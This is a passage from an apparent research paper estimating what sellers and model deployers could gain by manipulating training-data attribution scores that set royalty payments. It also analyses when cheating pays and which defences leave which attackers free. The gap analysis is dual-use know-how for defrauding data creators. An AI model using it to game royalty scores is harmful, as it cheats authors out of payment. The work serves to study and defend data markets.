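| Seller | NanoGPT on Shakespeare, TRAK | $3,500 | $9,200 | $5,700 |
| Deployer, strong unlearning | NanoGPT on books, TRAK | $720,000 | $260,000 | $460,000 |
| Deployer, strong unlearning | NanoGPT on books, LoGra | $720,000 | $600,000 | $120,000 |
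| Deployer, fine-tuning only | NanoGPT on books, TRAK | $720,000 | $650,000 | $70,000 |
| Deployer, fine-tuning only | NanoGPT on books, LoGra | $720,000 | $670,000 | $50,000 |

The fairest comparison is between the seller and the deployer who both faced NanoGPT and TRAK. The deployer's strongest attack gained about 80 times as much as the seller's, mainly because the deployer had more money at stake. The seller owned 20 of about 6,300 passages and raised the income from them by 163%, while the deployer cut its bill by a little under two thirds. To gain $460,000 from a 163% increase, the seller would have needed an honest income of about $282,000, more than a quarter of the pool.

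The deployer's advantage also depends on which attack it uses. Fine-tuning alone saves between $50,000 and $70,000, about as much as a seller's best result. Unlearning saves more but does more damage to the model.

Yadav and colleagues' results can't go in the table because they show how often an image reached a given rank, not what it earned. Converting that success rate to money requires a payment rule. Moving one image into the group that shares the pool would be worth $10,000 if the pool were split equally among the top 100 examples, but only $1,000 if it were split among the top 1,000.

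These amounts are not forecasts, because the models were tiny by commercial standards and a real pool could have far more claimants. A musician with an honest share of 0.001% would earn $10 from this pool, and the largest increase in the table would raise that to about $64. The deployer's saving depends on how much of the pool the authors would have earned honestly. If free data already took most of the paid places, the deployer would owe much less than $720,000 to begin with. Scores would also determine only part of the payment under a licence such as STIM's.

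Gains from the attack can't be summed across attackers because the number of paid places is fixed. Sellers who all altered their data equally well would mostly cancel out one another's gains, and each would still have paid for the attack.

Whether an attack is worth trying depends on its cost and the chance of getting caught. Let $x$ be a seller's honest income, $y$ their income from a successful attack, $c$ the cost of the attack, and $q$ the probability that the platform catches them. A seller who is caught loses the whole payment and an additional penalty $F$. Cheating pays on average if

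$$q < \frac{y-x-c}{y+F}$$

Queries might cost only a tenth of a cent each, or $157 for 157,000. If we ignore this cost and set $F$ to zero, the seller's attack stays profitable until the platform catches 84% of cheats in the logistic regression case, 46% in the ResNet-18 case and 62% in the NanoGPT case. If the platform also bans the cheats it catches, and they lose four further rounds of honest income, these thresholds fall to 52%, 15% and 25%. A platform with a mediocre filter could therefore deter many sellers with bans, although it would also have to avoid banning honest sellers of unusual data.

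Detection alone gives a deployer no reason to stop if it only has to repay the missing royalties when an auditor catches it. If auditors caught one such deployer in five, the penalty would have to be at least $1.84 million on top of repayment to make the strongest attack unprofitable. A court or regulator would hesitate to impose that much on a deployer that could plausibly say it was only improving its model.

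The risk of losing customers may deter a deployer that uses strong unlearning, but it is much less likely to deter one that can shift the scores with less damage to the model.

Who has a reason to look for cheating also depends on who is cheating. When a seller cheats, the extra income comes from other sellers, so the platform still pays out the same $1 million and loses little directly. The other sellers lose money but usually can't see one another's data. A deployer that cheats keeps royalties it should have paid, so it has no reason to investigate itself. An independent auditor is therefore most valuable where the deployer controls the payments.

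### Which defence constrains which attacker

A defence works only if the attacker doesn't control it. A platform's data filter may stop a dishonest seller, but it won't stop the platform itself. The table assumes that someone other than the attacker operates each defence. "Constrains" means that the defence removes or reduces an advantage. In some cases it does so only in principle, because researchers have not tested every defence against the attack.

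| Defence | Attackers it constrains | Attackers it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Filters for unusual or unnatural data | Sellers who alter their examples | Sellers who divide genuine data among accounts, and all insiders |
| Scores that ignore gradient size | Sellers who create outliers, and possibly deployers who fine-tune or unlearn | Sellers who copy data, and valuers who choose the performance measure |
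| Grouping of duplicates | Sellers who list copies | Sellers who split data without copying it |
| Identity checks | Sellers with several accounts | Separate sellers who cooperate, and all insiders |
| Truth-Shapley | Participants who misreport during retraining | Participants who use outside data or submit synthetic updates during training |
| Test points chosen after the model is final | Trainers who fit the scores to a known test set | Deployers, whose attack doesn't use the test points |
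| Proof of training | Trainers who depart from the agreed procedure | Sellers who altered their data beforehand, and deployers whose agreed procedure includes the fine-tuning |
| Proof of correct scoring | Valuers who report false scores | Valuers who proposed a favourable scoring rule, and observers |
| Scoring rules fixed in advance | Valuers who would choose the most favourable result | Valuers who can predict the result, and sellers who alter data |
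| A fixed pool reserved for authors | Deployers who shift credit to free data | Sellers, trainers and valuers who move money between authors |
| Differentially private noise on scores | Observers who seek private data | Anyone who manipulates the data, model or scoring rule |
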